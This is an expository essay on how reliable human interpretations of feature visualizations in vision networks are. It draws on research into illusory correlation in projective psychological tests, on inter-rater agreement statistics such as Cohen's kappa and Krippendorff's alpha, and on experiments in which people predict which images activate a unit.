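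King and Koehler gave half of the students a second version of the book with every personality score reversed. If the judgments had depended on the cases, the average judgments for the two versions should have been unrelated or opposite. Instead, they correlated at .83, so the students made almost the same judgments whichever version they read.

It is possible that the students saw no links and fell back on intuition because they felt they had to answer something. A second experiment, with 58 students, addressed this by building in real and nearly perfect correlations. Half of these ran in the direction that graphologists expect and half ran against it. The judgment scale went from −4 to 4, where a positive score meant that the student had the direction right:

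| Handwriting | Data fit the expectation | Data contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Small (modest or egotistical) | 1.83 | 0.55 |
| Large (modest or egotistical) | 2.03 | 0.45 |
| Compact (introverted or extroverted) | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| Fast (cautious or impulsive) | 2.14 | −1.55 |

For handwriting size, the students noticed a real pattern that ran against expectation, though they greatly underestimated its strength. But when fast writers were almost all cautious, the students reported that fast writers were impulsive. King and Koehler suggest this happened partly because "fast" and "impulsive" had the strongest association in meaning. Speed is also hard to judge from a finished page, so the students could see a sample as fast or slow to suit the profile next to it. Feature visualizations are often ambiguous in the same way.

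Telling people about the problem probably isn't enough. Watts and colleagues note that warnings have done little against other biases, such as hindsight bias, and they knew of no equivalent test for illusory correlation. They do cite one study in which people saw fewer false links once they understood the conditions in which they tend to make mistakes. King and Koehler gave a milder warning, which didn't prevent the effect.

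### The dispute over whether the tests work

Clinicians can see some links that don't exist and still be right about others. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over the separate question of whether any interpretation of an inkblot is true of the client.

In 1974 the psychologist John Exner published the Comprehensive System, detailed rules for giving and scoring the Rorschach, with tables of how ordinary people score. The system restored the test's reputation for a time. In 2000, Lilienfeld and colleagues reviewed the evidence and assessed the validity of individual scores rather than of the Rorschach as a whole. They counted a score as supported only if independent research groups had consistently found, in several rigorous studies, that it was related to a particular symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait.

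Focused reviews of the literature supported only four scores. Two detect disordered thinking or psychosis, one predicts how well treatment will go, and one is related to dependent behaviour. Only one belonged to the Comprehensive System. Other reviews had found no well-demonstrated relation between colour answers and emotional control, between shading answers and anxiety, or between the content of the answers and aggression.

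The scoring had problems too. Trained scorers agreed closely on only about half of the system's scores. Clients who gave more answers looked more disturbed on various scores simply because they had more chances to say something that counted as a sign of disturbance. The tables of normal scores also seem to have been wrong. When other researchers tested 123 Californians who were not patients, about one in six scored in the pathological range for schizophrenia, and 29% saw a reflection in at least one blot, which was supposed to be a rare sign of narcissism.

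Earlier analyses that pooled many Rorschach scores found an average correlation of about .30 between the scores and what they were meant to indicate. Lilienfeld and colleagues thought this figure might be too high because the analyses included only published studies. They also pointed out that a clinician can't use such an average to judge whether a particular score is good for a particular purpose.

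Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, called the review slanted. They were defending the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), in which people make up stories about pictures of ambiguous social situations. They listed many findings from research that scores these stories, such as that people who score high on a need to achieve tend to do well in business. The reviewers partly agreed, replying that they had already counted the achievement scores among the few with support. But they added that the average correlations with real achievement were only about .2, and that most clinicians interpret the stories by impression and don't use such scores.

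The defenders' most important contribution came in 2013, when Mihura and colleagues analysed the Comprehensive System score by score. *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?* (Ales, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the results. Judged against outside criteria rather than clients' reports about themselves, 26 scores had good or excellent validity, meaning a correlation of at least .21. The overall average was .27, close to the old figure of .30, but psychologists could now see which scores accounted for it.

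Burin, Pignolo and colleagues (2019) report in *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion* that Rorschach scores had an average correlation of only .08 with clients' own reports. They take the gap between this and the correlations with outside criteria as a sign that the Rorschach picks up things people don't know about themselves. It might, but Lilienfeld and colleagues had already complained that one can use this kind of argument to dismiss most negative results. The correlations with outside criteria are better evidence for the test.

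In 2015 Wood and colleagues, who had been among the Rorschach's harshest critics, responded to the new analysis. One of them had earlier called for a moratorium on using the test in clinics and courts. The group now withdrew that call, but only for four scores, the "Cognitive Quartet", which they accepted as valid information about cognitive ability and impairment. Burin and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as the critics admitting the test's validity, because the passage they quote is explicitly about the four scores.

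Ales and colleagues go further, writing that recent reviews have refuted the claim that the Rorschach is invalid. They recommend R-PAS, a newer system that keeps only selected scores. Two of the group, Meyer and Mihura, helped create it. Their own experiment, with 60 Italian adults who took the test by video call, tested whether remote testing changes the results. For validity, they still rely largely on the 2013 analysis. Dismissing the whole test as worthless no longer looks tenable, nor does the old practice of interpreting whatever a client happens to see.

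The inkblot scores with the best support tend to sample directly the behaviour they are meant to measure. For example, a person with disordered thinking tends to describe an inkblot in a disordered way. Links that depend on symbolism, such as the one between seeing eyes and being suspicious, have mostly failed. The dependency score is an exception, because it has support even though it relies on symbolic answers about things such as food and mouths.

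### What carries over to feature visualization

These findings apply to neural networks only by analogy. The psychologists studied people, so their experiments can suggest how viewers of feature visualizations might go wrong, but not how often they do. The Draw-a-Person test is the closer parallel. In that test, a clinician interprets a picture drawn by a client whose mind nobody can inspect directly. The unit corresponds to the client, and the researcher to the clinician.

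The Chapmans' random pairing translates easily into a control. To check whether they had projected the diagonal composition onto their exemplars, Szokalski and Modrzejewski could take 40 features, shuffle the sets of exemplars among the synthetic pictures, and ask people who don't know about the shuffling what each picture has in common with its set. Suppose those people name a convincing shared property for 30 of the 40 shuffled pairs, and another group does so for 32 of the 40 true pairs. Finding a shared property would then be almost worthless as evidence. If the first number were 5, the diagonal would be much more believable. (This control leaves the network alone. Replacing the network with an untrained one is a separate check.)

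Mismatched pairs would also show which interpretations viewers make too readily. If viewers report faces whatever exemplars they see, "detects faces" needs stronger evidence than a claim they rarely make by mistake. As with the Californians who saw reflections, a sign means little until someone has counted how often it occurs in ordinary cases. Before treating a pair of dark spots as evidence about channel 88, a researcher should know how many other units' pictures contain them.

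The Rorschach dispute became more productive once people argued about individual scores instead of the whole test. Garb, Wood and colleagues advise psychologists to learn the validity of each score so that they can avoid the invalid ones. Claims about what a unit represents also need to be checked separately. Evidence that people can usually recognize textures in feature visualizations would not support a claim about objects. The claim that "channel 88 responds to brown fur around eyes" needs separate tests for the colour, the fur and the eyes.

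The third practice worth borrowing is fixed scoring. Before looking at the pictures, the researcher writes down what will count as eyes, perhaps two dark round spots of similar size side by side, and then counts the pictures that meet the rule. Limiting each viewer to the same number of claims per unit also matters, because someone who offers ten descriptions will be right more often than someone who offers two, just as talkative clients collected more signs of illness. A scoring rule makes interpretations repeatable but doesn't ensure that they are true. Lilienfeld and two colleagues tried a TAT score for how far ahead people think. Raters agreed on it perfectly, but it was related to almost nothing else the researchers measured.

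A written rule also makes it harder to explain away evidence against an interpretation. If a client told violent TAT stories but behaved meekly, some clinicians concluded that he was aggressive underneath and had built up a defence against it. If he behaved violently, they took that as confirmation too. An interpretability researcher who thinks a unit represents dogs can do the same by deciding that a picture without eyes shows a dog "from an unusual angle", and then nothing the unit does could count against the claim.

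### Where the analogy fails

The Rorschach uses inkblots to learn about the person looking at them. If someone who sees threatening faces everywhere turns out to be fearful, the test has worked. In feature visualization, the goal is to learn about the network, so whatever the viewer reads into the image is an error. Neither the 26 supported Rorschach scores nor the failed ones are therefore evidence for or against reading feature visualizations. The relevant evidence is about how clinicians, and the students who stood in for them, interpreted the responses.

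That evidence also comes from worse conditions than researchers face with feature visualizations. The Chapmans removed every real link from their materials, so any link a student reported had to be false. Activation maximization builds the picture from the unit's own gradients, and there is usually something real to find. The experiments show that a viewer's sense of having seen a pattern is poor evidence for it, but not that the pattern is probably absent. In King and Koehler's second experiment, people did notice some real patterns they had no reason to expect.

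The errors may also arise differently. The Chapmans' students had to form an impression across many cases and then recall it, and word associations influenced that impression. A viewer needs only one image to see a face in two spots and a blob, with no memory of other cases. We can't infer the size of the effect in one setting from its size in the other.

Researchers can test a network as often as they like, which is its most useful difference from a person taking a projective test. A Rorschach client might give 20 answers in an hour and may remember them at the next session. A network with fixed weights gives the same activation for the same image every time, and a researcher can remove the eyes from 10,000 photographs and measure the activation for each. Researchers can check their interpretation of a unit against its exact activation, but psychologists had to check their scores against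 diagnoses, which are fallible and may depend on some of the same odd remarks that the test picks up.

However, testing a claim about dogs still requires human judgment. The network supplies the activation for each photograph, but a person has to decide which photographs show a dog's face. Someone who has already seen the unit's feature visualization, or knows how strongly each photograph activated the unit, may decide doubtful cases in favour of the interpretation. Whoever labels the photographs should therefore not see the visualization or the activations.

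## If several viewers agree, is the feature real?

A single viewer may be projecting, so an obvious precaution is to show the same pictures to several people and compare their answers. But the percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement, because two people who call almost every picture an animal will nearly always match, whatever the pictures show.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It applies when two raters sort the same items into categories:

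κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the raters gave the same answer. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would be expected to match if each rater kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

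Suppose two raters look at 100 images and decide whether each one shows part of an animal:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 40 | 20 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 30 |

The raters agree on 70 of the 100 images, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.70. Rater A says yes to 60 images and rater B to 50. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say yes to 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the images and no to 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, so the chance agreement p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means that their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

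That figure is quite uncertain. Its standard error is roughly √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e), or 0.09 for these 100 images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.58. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting such intervals and analysing the pattern of the disagreements. When the raters in this table disagreed, A was the one who said yes twice as often as B. Rater A may have a broader idea of what counts as part of an animal, and a clearer definition might remove some of the disagreement.

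### When nearly every answer is the same

Now suppose that both raters say yes to 90 of 100 images and disagree on the other ten, with each rater saying yes to five of those. They agree on 90% of the images. But each says yes 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. Raw agreement is higher than in the earlier case, at 90% instead of 70%, but kappa has fallen from 0.40 to just below zero.

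This happens with real data too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who made a yes-or-no judgment about each of 60 eyes and agreed on 53, or 88%. They both said yes to 52 eyes and no to one, and kappa was 0.18. If the 53 agreements had instead been 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, kappa would have been 0.77. The skew can arise because almost all the items really belong in one category or because of how the raters judge them. One rater who leans towards a particular answer can be enough, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*.

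Some statisticians prefer measures that are less affected by the skew. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa fixes chance agreement at 0.50 for two categories, which gives 0.80 for the 90-image case, while another measure, AC1, gives about 0.89. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* finds that AC1 stays very close to the raw agreement when all the matching answers fall in one category.

For feature visualizations, the low kappa is the more useful warning. The two raters never both rejected an image, so the table doesn't show that they can tell an animal part from anything else. They may have been right about all 90 images, but two people who said yes out of habit would have produced the same table. Using a different formula can't fix this. The researcher needs to add pictures that probably don't show animals, such as some from other units, and should report all four counts with whichever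 statistic they choose.

Kappas from different studies are not always comparable. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports 86% raw agreement on 120 images and a kappa of 0.72, which the statisticians Landis and Koch called "substantial". But the calculation assumes 50% chance agreement instead of computing it from the raters' answers. The reason given is that each image comes from near the boundary between two stages of a process, so the two stages should be about equally common. The 86% also covers other questions with more skewed answers, for which actual chance agreement may well have been higher.

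### More raters, graded answers and free text

Cohen's kappa handles only two raters at a time. With more, researchers can average it over all pairs or use Fleiss's kappa, which pools the raters. Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when some ratings are missing or when some disagreements are worse than others:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole study regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as a disagreement of 1. On a four-point scale of how clearly a picture shows fur, a rating of 1 against a 4 can count for much more than a 1 against a 2.

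*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) used an ordinal alpha to measure agreement among three people who judged 306 items. One of them abstained on 14 items, but the other 904 ratings still counted, and alpha was 0.79. The study drew equal numbers of items with low, middling and high scores on an automatic measure, which also guards against the skew problem.

An intraclass correlation suits numerical ratings, such as a viewer's estimate of a unit's activation from 0 to 100. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between units. If the variance between units is 3 and the variance between ratings of the same unit is 1, the intraclass correlation is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Averaging four raters cuts the variance within units to 0.25 and raises the correlation to 0.92, so researchers should state whether they mean one rater or the average. If the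 actual numbers matter, they should also choose a version that measures absolute agreement. Otherwise, two viewers can appear to agree perfectly even if one's estimates are always 20 points higher than the other's.

Free-text labels need another step, because "dog snouts" and "muzzles" are different strings with nearly the same meaning. Coders can, for example, sort the labels into categories. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss's kappa to raters who may put one item in several categories. This extension would suit a label such as "cats and cars" for a polysemantic unit.

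The people who code viewers' descriptions can also disagree. *Face2Text* (2018), a collection of written descriptions of faces, had nine people answer fixed questions about the same 20 descriptions. Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was at least 0.7 for most questions, but only 0.48 for whether a description contained an inference. Some coders counted a person's age or nationality as an inference and others didn't. A coder faces a similar problem when deciding whether "dog" merely describes a brown, furry shape or goes beyond it.

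Researchers must also choose the categories before scoring, since broad ones make agreement easier. Raters who write "dog snout", "cat ear" and "horse leg" agree completely if all animal parts count as one category, and not at all if answers are grouped by type of animal.

Software can compare the wording instead. BERTScore, for instance, uses a language model to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. This takes little work, but a score of zero doesn't correspond to chance agreement, and the score doesn't measure whether two labels make the same claim about the unit.

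### How much do people agree about units?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more, usually after showing them images that strongly activate the unit. They computed Cohen's kappa for every pair of participants who had judged the same photographs, and the averages were at most about 0.40. If both answers were about equally common, a kappa of 0.40 means that two participants gave the same answer on roughly 70% of the trials.

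Participants who had seen only synthetic images made less similar decisions than those who had seen unaltered photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more familiar with photographs and so pick up the same information from them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Carelessness also lowers agreement, even when the pictures are clear. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked nine crowdworkers per photograph whether it contained something unambiguous, such as a lizard. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If two such workers make errors independently and half of the photographs contain a lizard, they will agree on 77% of the photographs but have a kappa of only 0.55. If 1% of the photographs contain one, kappa falls to about 0.05. A low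 kappa can therefore reflect careless raters or a rare object, so it isn't enough on its own to conclude that a unit has no meaning.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) provides the largest set of human labels, collected to train MILAN, a program that describes units in words. Three people labeled each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. They saw the 15 photographs that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and summarized them in a sentence. The average similarity between people's labels, measured by BERTScore, ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the networks.

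In the published examples, three people labelled one unit "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs", which is close to agreement. For another, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three of these labels may fit the same 15 photographs, but they lead to different predictions. A garden hose should activate a unit that responds to long, thin objects, but probably not one that responds to brown snakes.

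Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found these labels too inconsistent to serve as correct answers in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. They took 103 units for which at least two of the three labels were similar, and compared the labels with the output of three automatic description methods. Labelling every unit "depictions" beat all three methods on each of three measures of text similarity. On one measure, "depictions" had an average similarity of 0.25 to people's labels, while those labels averaged only 0.12 with each other. A vague word is moderately similar to everything, so an uninformative label may get a high similarity score.

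People agree much more when they only have to judge an interpretation that someone else has written. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers who study sparse autoencoders independently rated interpretations of 40 features. For 37 of the 40, they agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible enough to pass (kappa 0.83). They agreed less when they had to assign relation labels (kappa 0.58). These figures aren't directly comparable with MILAN's, since the tasks, raters and measures all differed. Still, reading a proposed label probably makes it easier to see what the label describes, and the same label sways both readers toward the same interpretation.

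### Why agreement is not enough

Low agreement weakens an interpretation. By a standard result in test theory, one rater's numerical scores cannot correlate with the truth more strongly than the square root of their reliability. The correlation can therefore be at most 0.63 when reliability is 0.40 and at most 0.95 when reliability is 0.90, but even then it can be zero.

The limit applies to typical raters, but an individual can still be right. Someone who knows birds might recognize a species where everyone else writes "feathers". Oikarinen and colleagues warn that using crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions for this reason. Raters can also disagree because a unit is polysemantic and each has noticed a different part of what it responds to. Each label may then be partly true, but the disagreement is a reason to doubt that any of them is a full description.

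High agreement is harder to interpret because kappa's chance term, p_e, covers only the agreement expected from raters who answer without looking at the image. It doesn't correct for viewers who look carefully at the same ambiguous shape and make the same mistake. Ten viewers may all see a dog in an accurate picture of the fur that activates channel 88. Their kappa across a varied set of pictures could be close to 1 even if the channel responds only to fur.

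Agreement among raters is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a lizard, and each rater is independently wrong 13% of the time. Two raters will both report a lizard in about 76 of the photographs that have one and in about 167 that don't, so a photograph they agree on has only a 31% chance of containing a lizard. A third yes raises the chance to 75%, and more would soon make it nearly certain. (Oikarinen and colleagues use this kind of calculation to combine ratings.) But if a lizard-shaped branch fools everyone, adding raters won't correct the mistake.

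The Chapmans' clinicians and students shared expectations of this kind and agreed about links that were false. Zimmermann and colleagues found a hint of something similar with networks. Their participants' choices most closely matched a simple rule that uses no information about the unit: choose the photograph whose covered patch hides the less eye-catching area. People may have been following their own attention more than the reference images. However, a person can also match a fixed rule more often than they match another person because the rule makes no careless mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that the network may itself have learned to use the parts of an image that people find important.

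People who give a feature the same label can still have different ideas of what it represents. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) showed 16 people photographs for two sparse-autoencoder features. Most people named "branches" for one and "water" for the other. The participants then predicted how strongly different parts of new images would activate each feature. For "water", the correlation between a person's predictions and the real activations averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across people. For "branches", the average was 0.51 and the standard deviation was 0.15.

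Some of the new images didn't activate the feature at all. Seven of the 16 people identified all or nearly all of these, and Chiaburu and colleagues found that those seven had written more detailed descriptions earlier. The study shows that people who choose the same word may expect the unit to respond to quite different images, but it covered only two features, so it can't show how common this is.

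Agreement is more convincing when the label is unexpected. If independent viewers all write "the top edges of horizontal objects", their agreement is less likely to come from a shared habit than if they all write "faces".

### Designing a rating study

Researchers should first draw the units at random, before anyone has looked at the pictures, because choosing units with striking pictures will produce more agreement than exists in the network as a whole. Oikarinen and colleagues did this with 100 neurons from each of two networks. If the claim is about a single unit, such as channel 88, researchers can hide it among 99 random ones so that raters don't know which one the claim is about.

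Each rater should write a label alone, before seeing anyone else's, and without knowing the layer or the expected answer. Many people in the field have learned that early layers respond to edges and later ones to objects, so raters who know the layer may name an edge or an object because they expect one. File names and the order of the pictures can reveal the same information.

The rating form should offer "no clear meaning" as an ordinary answer. The instructions for the MILAN labels asked annotators to summarize whatever the highlighted regions contained, so an annotator who saw no pattern had little choice but to write something. The researcher should also score "no clear meaning" as its own category, not as a missing rating. Suppose two raters both choose it for 60 of 100 units and give matching labels for 36 of the other 40. Reporting only their 90% agreement on the units they labelled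 would hide that they found no clear meaning in the other 60.

Some quality control is necessary, but removing people merely for disagreeing with the majority would inflate agreement. A safer method is to include a few trials with obvious answers, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, and to set the pass mark in advance. Bai and colleagues instead checked whether each worker's answers were consistent. Crowdworkers rated four descriptions of each unit and then picked the best, and the researchers discarded a response if the chosen description wasn't among those the worker had rated highest. For one network, only 1,744 of 2,400 responses passed.

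After viewers have written their labels, the coders who sort the labels into categories should receive them in random order, without knowing which ones describe the same unit. A coder who knows that "muzzle" and "brown texture" describe the same unit may put them in the same category for that reason.

These precautions don't remove expectations that all the raters share, so the study should also estimate how much agreement those expectations produce. Zimmermann and colleagues had one group make the same choices without seeing any reference images. Members of such a group have learned nothing about the unit, so any agreement among them must come from the photographs and from people's habits. Only agreement above that level can count as evidence that the reference images helped.

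It also helps to compare a group that sees only the synthetic images with a group that sees only the natural exemplars. The image prior can mislead only the first group, and backgrounds that recur in the photographs are more likely to mislead the second. If both groups independently describe fur, neither error easily explains the agreement. Both groups could still write "dog", however, if all their members associate brown fur with dogs.

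## Do the images help people predict what a unit responds to?

Two groups of viewers can agree that a unit responds to dogs and both be wrong. Asking them to predict the unit's responses tests their label against the unit itself. If the pictures show viewers what a unit responds to, those viewers should be able to tell which of several new photographs will activate it, and a single run of the network gives the correct answer.

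### The forced-choice task

In the usual test, a participant studies a set of reference images that strongly activate one unit, often next to a set that barely activates it. The researcher then shows two new photographs, called query images, and asks which one strongly activates the unit. Participants must choose one, so those who have learned nothing from the references should be right half the time.

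Suppose a participant knows the answer on a share k of the trials and tosses a coin on the rest. The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

At 82% accuracy k is 0.64, and at 67% it is 0.34. People also have hunches that fall between knowing and guessing, so k is only a rough guide, but a score in the sixties is still low. Adding options makes a lucky guess less likely. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 participants had to find one strongly activating and one strongly inhibiting image among seven distractors, so a guess would find the activating one about one time in nine.

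The task measures validity rather than reliability, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what other viewers think. But participants can choose correctly without interpreting the references, for example by picking the photograph with the same shade of brown. They can also choose correctly with a false interpretation. Someone who thinks that channel 88 detects dog faces will pick a spaniel over a bus, and will be right even if the channel responds only to fur. A high score therefore shows that the references contain usable information about the unit, but not that any particular label is true.

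### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used GoogLeNet and the 2017 techniques. Participants saw the two query photographs in the middle of the screen, with nine strongly activating reference images on one side and nine weakly activating ones on the other. The references were synthetic images in one condition and natural exemplars in another, and a third condition had no references.

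Borowski and colleagues chose the two query photographs from the extremes of a set of 50,000 to give participants the best possible chance. One was among the 20 that activated the unit least, and the other ranked between 91st and 110th from the top. They also told participants after every trial whether they had been right. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

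In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 units in each condition. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with natural exemplars (photographs), and close to 50% without reference images. They were also more confident with natural exemplars and, on correct trials, answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

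A second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts. The experts did no better than the lay people (p = 0.44, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 44% of the time). This supports using crowdworkers, though 23 people are too few to rule out a modest advantage for experts. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph, so the advantage of photographs doesn't depend on seeing nine at once.

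Critics had suspected that published visualizations show unusually clear units. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were ones that researchers had picked for being interpretable, and participants did not do significantly better on these than on the random ones, with either kind of reference. I would not lean on this too heavily if I were

 choosing pictures for a paper, because nine units make a weak test, and an analysis that pooled the two kinds of reference did find a small advantage for the hand-picked units (p = 0.035).

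In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 260 crowdworkers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference. The table gives the results for nine strong and nine weak references.

| Participants | Synthetic | Natural | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, in the laboratory | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| 23 experts and lay people, in the laboratory | 72% | 91% | – |
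| 260 crowdworkers, online | 65% | 84% | – |

Photographs scored higher than synthetic images in every experiment, but the score for synthetic images fell from 82% to 65%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the experiments used different people and some different units. The often-quoted 82% is the highest of the three scores for synthetic images.

The synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once the activations matched, but the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Matching the photographs' activations may therefore make synthetic images harder to read, at least with the 2017 techniques.

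Photographs weren't better for every unit. For one unit, nine of the ten experts were right with photographs and four with synthetic images, and for another the counts were reversed. With only ten answers per unit these counts are noisy, but they support the usual advice to look at both kinds of image.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Defenders of synthetic images reasonably replied to these results that a participant can choose the right photograph by looking for the lawn instead of the dog, so the task doesn't measure how well synthetic images separate the two.

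Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a task in which both query images show the same scene. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering about 16% of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

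The study involved 323 crowdworkers, and the analysis used 50 in each of five conditions, with 18 trials per person:

| References or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Natural exemplars, a mixture, or blurred exemplars | 66–67% |
| No references | 60% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the more uniform area | 63% |

People were about seven points more accurate with synthetic images than with no references, and four points more accurate than rules that ignore the unit. Synthetic images had no advantage over photographs. A mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than either kind alone, although combining them was expected to help.

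Carelessness is unlikely to explain the crowdworkers' scores, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher. The test was difficult partly because the two squares had similar effects on the activation in some photographs. Accuracy tended to rise as the difference between the effects grew.

The blurred exemplars make the result harder to interpret. Only the patch that mattered most to the unit was in focus, which pointed viewers almost directly to the cause, yet these images helped no more than ordinary photographs. The task may therefore be unable to separate good references from mediocre ones, in which case equal scores are weak evidence that synthetic images and photographs are equally informative. The squares also had a fixed size and shape, so they often can't have covered the relevant detail neatly. In their summary of the study, Zimmermann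 and colleagues say that feature visualizations still have an important place in the field, but that people need realistic expectations of them.

### Why 50% is often the wrong comparison

Participants without references scored 60% on the covered photographs because the photographs themselves contain clues. A photograph that strongly activates a unit often has a conspicuous object in it, and covering that object often lowers the activation. People who guess that covering a dog lowers the activation more than covering the sky will therefore be right more than half the time, whatever the unit.

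Suppose a participant who has seen synthetic images gets 28 of 40 such trials right. How strongly this suggests that the images helped depends on how well people score without them. Someone guessing at 50% would get at least 28 right with a probability of about 0.01, but someone who scores 60% without reference images would do so with a probability of about 0.13. At the usual 5% threshold, the participant needs at least 26 correct answers to score significantly above the 50% baseline, and at least 30 if the baseline is 60%.

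The 60% is an estimate, so a real study should compare two groups instead of treating it as a known number. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 67%, a researcher needs about 740 trials in each group, even if every answer is independent. The 2021 study had 900 trials per group. A study with five participants and 40 trials each could easily miss a benefit of this size.

Researchers also need to measure the baseline separately for each set of query images, with a group that sees no references. The baseline was close to 50% when Borowski and colleagues showed two different photographs, and 60% when participants chose between two squares on one photograph.

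### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) returned to the task that uses two different photographs and applied it to 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks. Each participant completed 40 real trials and five obvious ones.

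Participants did not score better on larger networks or on networks trained on more data. With natural exemplars, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. There was some reason to expect an improvement, because a network with more units has less need to pack several features into one unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

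Natural exemplars helped people more than synthetic images did in all seven networks for which the researchers tested both. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they didn't trust the available method. Synthetic images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one, which fits the idea that such networks produce less noise, but natural exemplars still helped much more than synthetic images for that network.

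People learned less from the synthetic images than from photographs, and this can't be because the search failed to find images that strongly activate each unit. The researchers adjusted the procedure for each unit until its synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

Participants who felt sure of their answers were more often right for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images. Feeling sure about a synthetic image is therefore little evidence that a viewer has understood the unit.

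All of these scores are for extreme query images, taken from roughly the top and bottom 200 of about 1.28 million photographs. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers also tested less extreme images. They took the strong query image from the 99th percentile of activations, where over 12,000 photographs activate the unit more, and the weak one from the opposite end. Accuracy dropped almost to 50% with synthetic references. It also dropped sharply with natural exemplars, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme images were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

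The harder test may be unfair. If a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to another below it, references from the top can't prepare anyone for the photographs below. The researchers answer that activations form a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the top, so the query images should still belong to the same kind of behaviour. But they show the distributions for only 15 units of GoogLeNet, not for the networks in the harder test. Content can also change gradually within a smooth distribution, as in the DINOv3 feature that moved from empty courts to tennis balls.

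But if the content does change, that counts against the interpretation as well as the test, because a label such as "detects tennis balls" is normally meant to cover more than a few hundred photographs in a million. People may still have read the synthetic images correctly, but learned about only a very small part of the unit's behaviour.

Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023), in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, made the choice harder in another way. To establish how much feature visualizations can reveal at best, they had participants match five sets of natural exemplars with visualizations. Random matching gets one of the five right on average, or 20%. The wrong answers are also more tempting than in the two-option task, because each is a set that some other unit responds to strongly. Knowing that a unit prefers animals to furniture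 isn't enough to identify its set if three of the five units do. They concluded that the visualizations don't sufficiently explain the units.

### Choosing by elimination

Three participants in the first laboratory study said that the weakly activating reference images were important to their decisions. If those references all show corn and one of the query images does too, a participant can pick the other query image without knowing what the unit responds to.

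Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They took trials from the 2023 study, kept the weakly activating references, and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. If people had been relying on the strong references, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32 (46 participants), both significantly above chance. A group shown no references would not have revealed this, because its members don't see the weak ones either.

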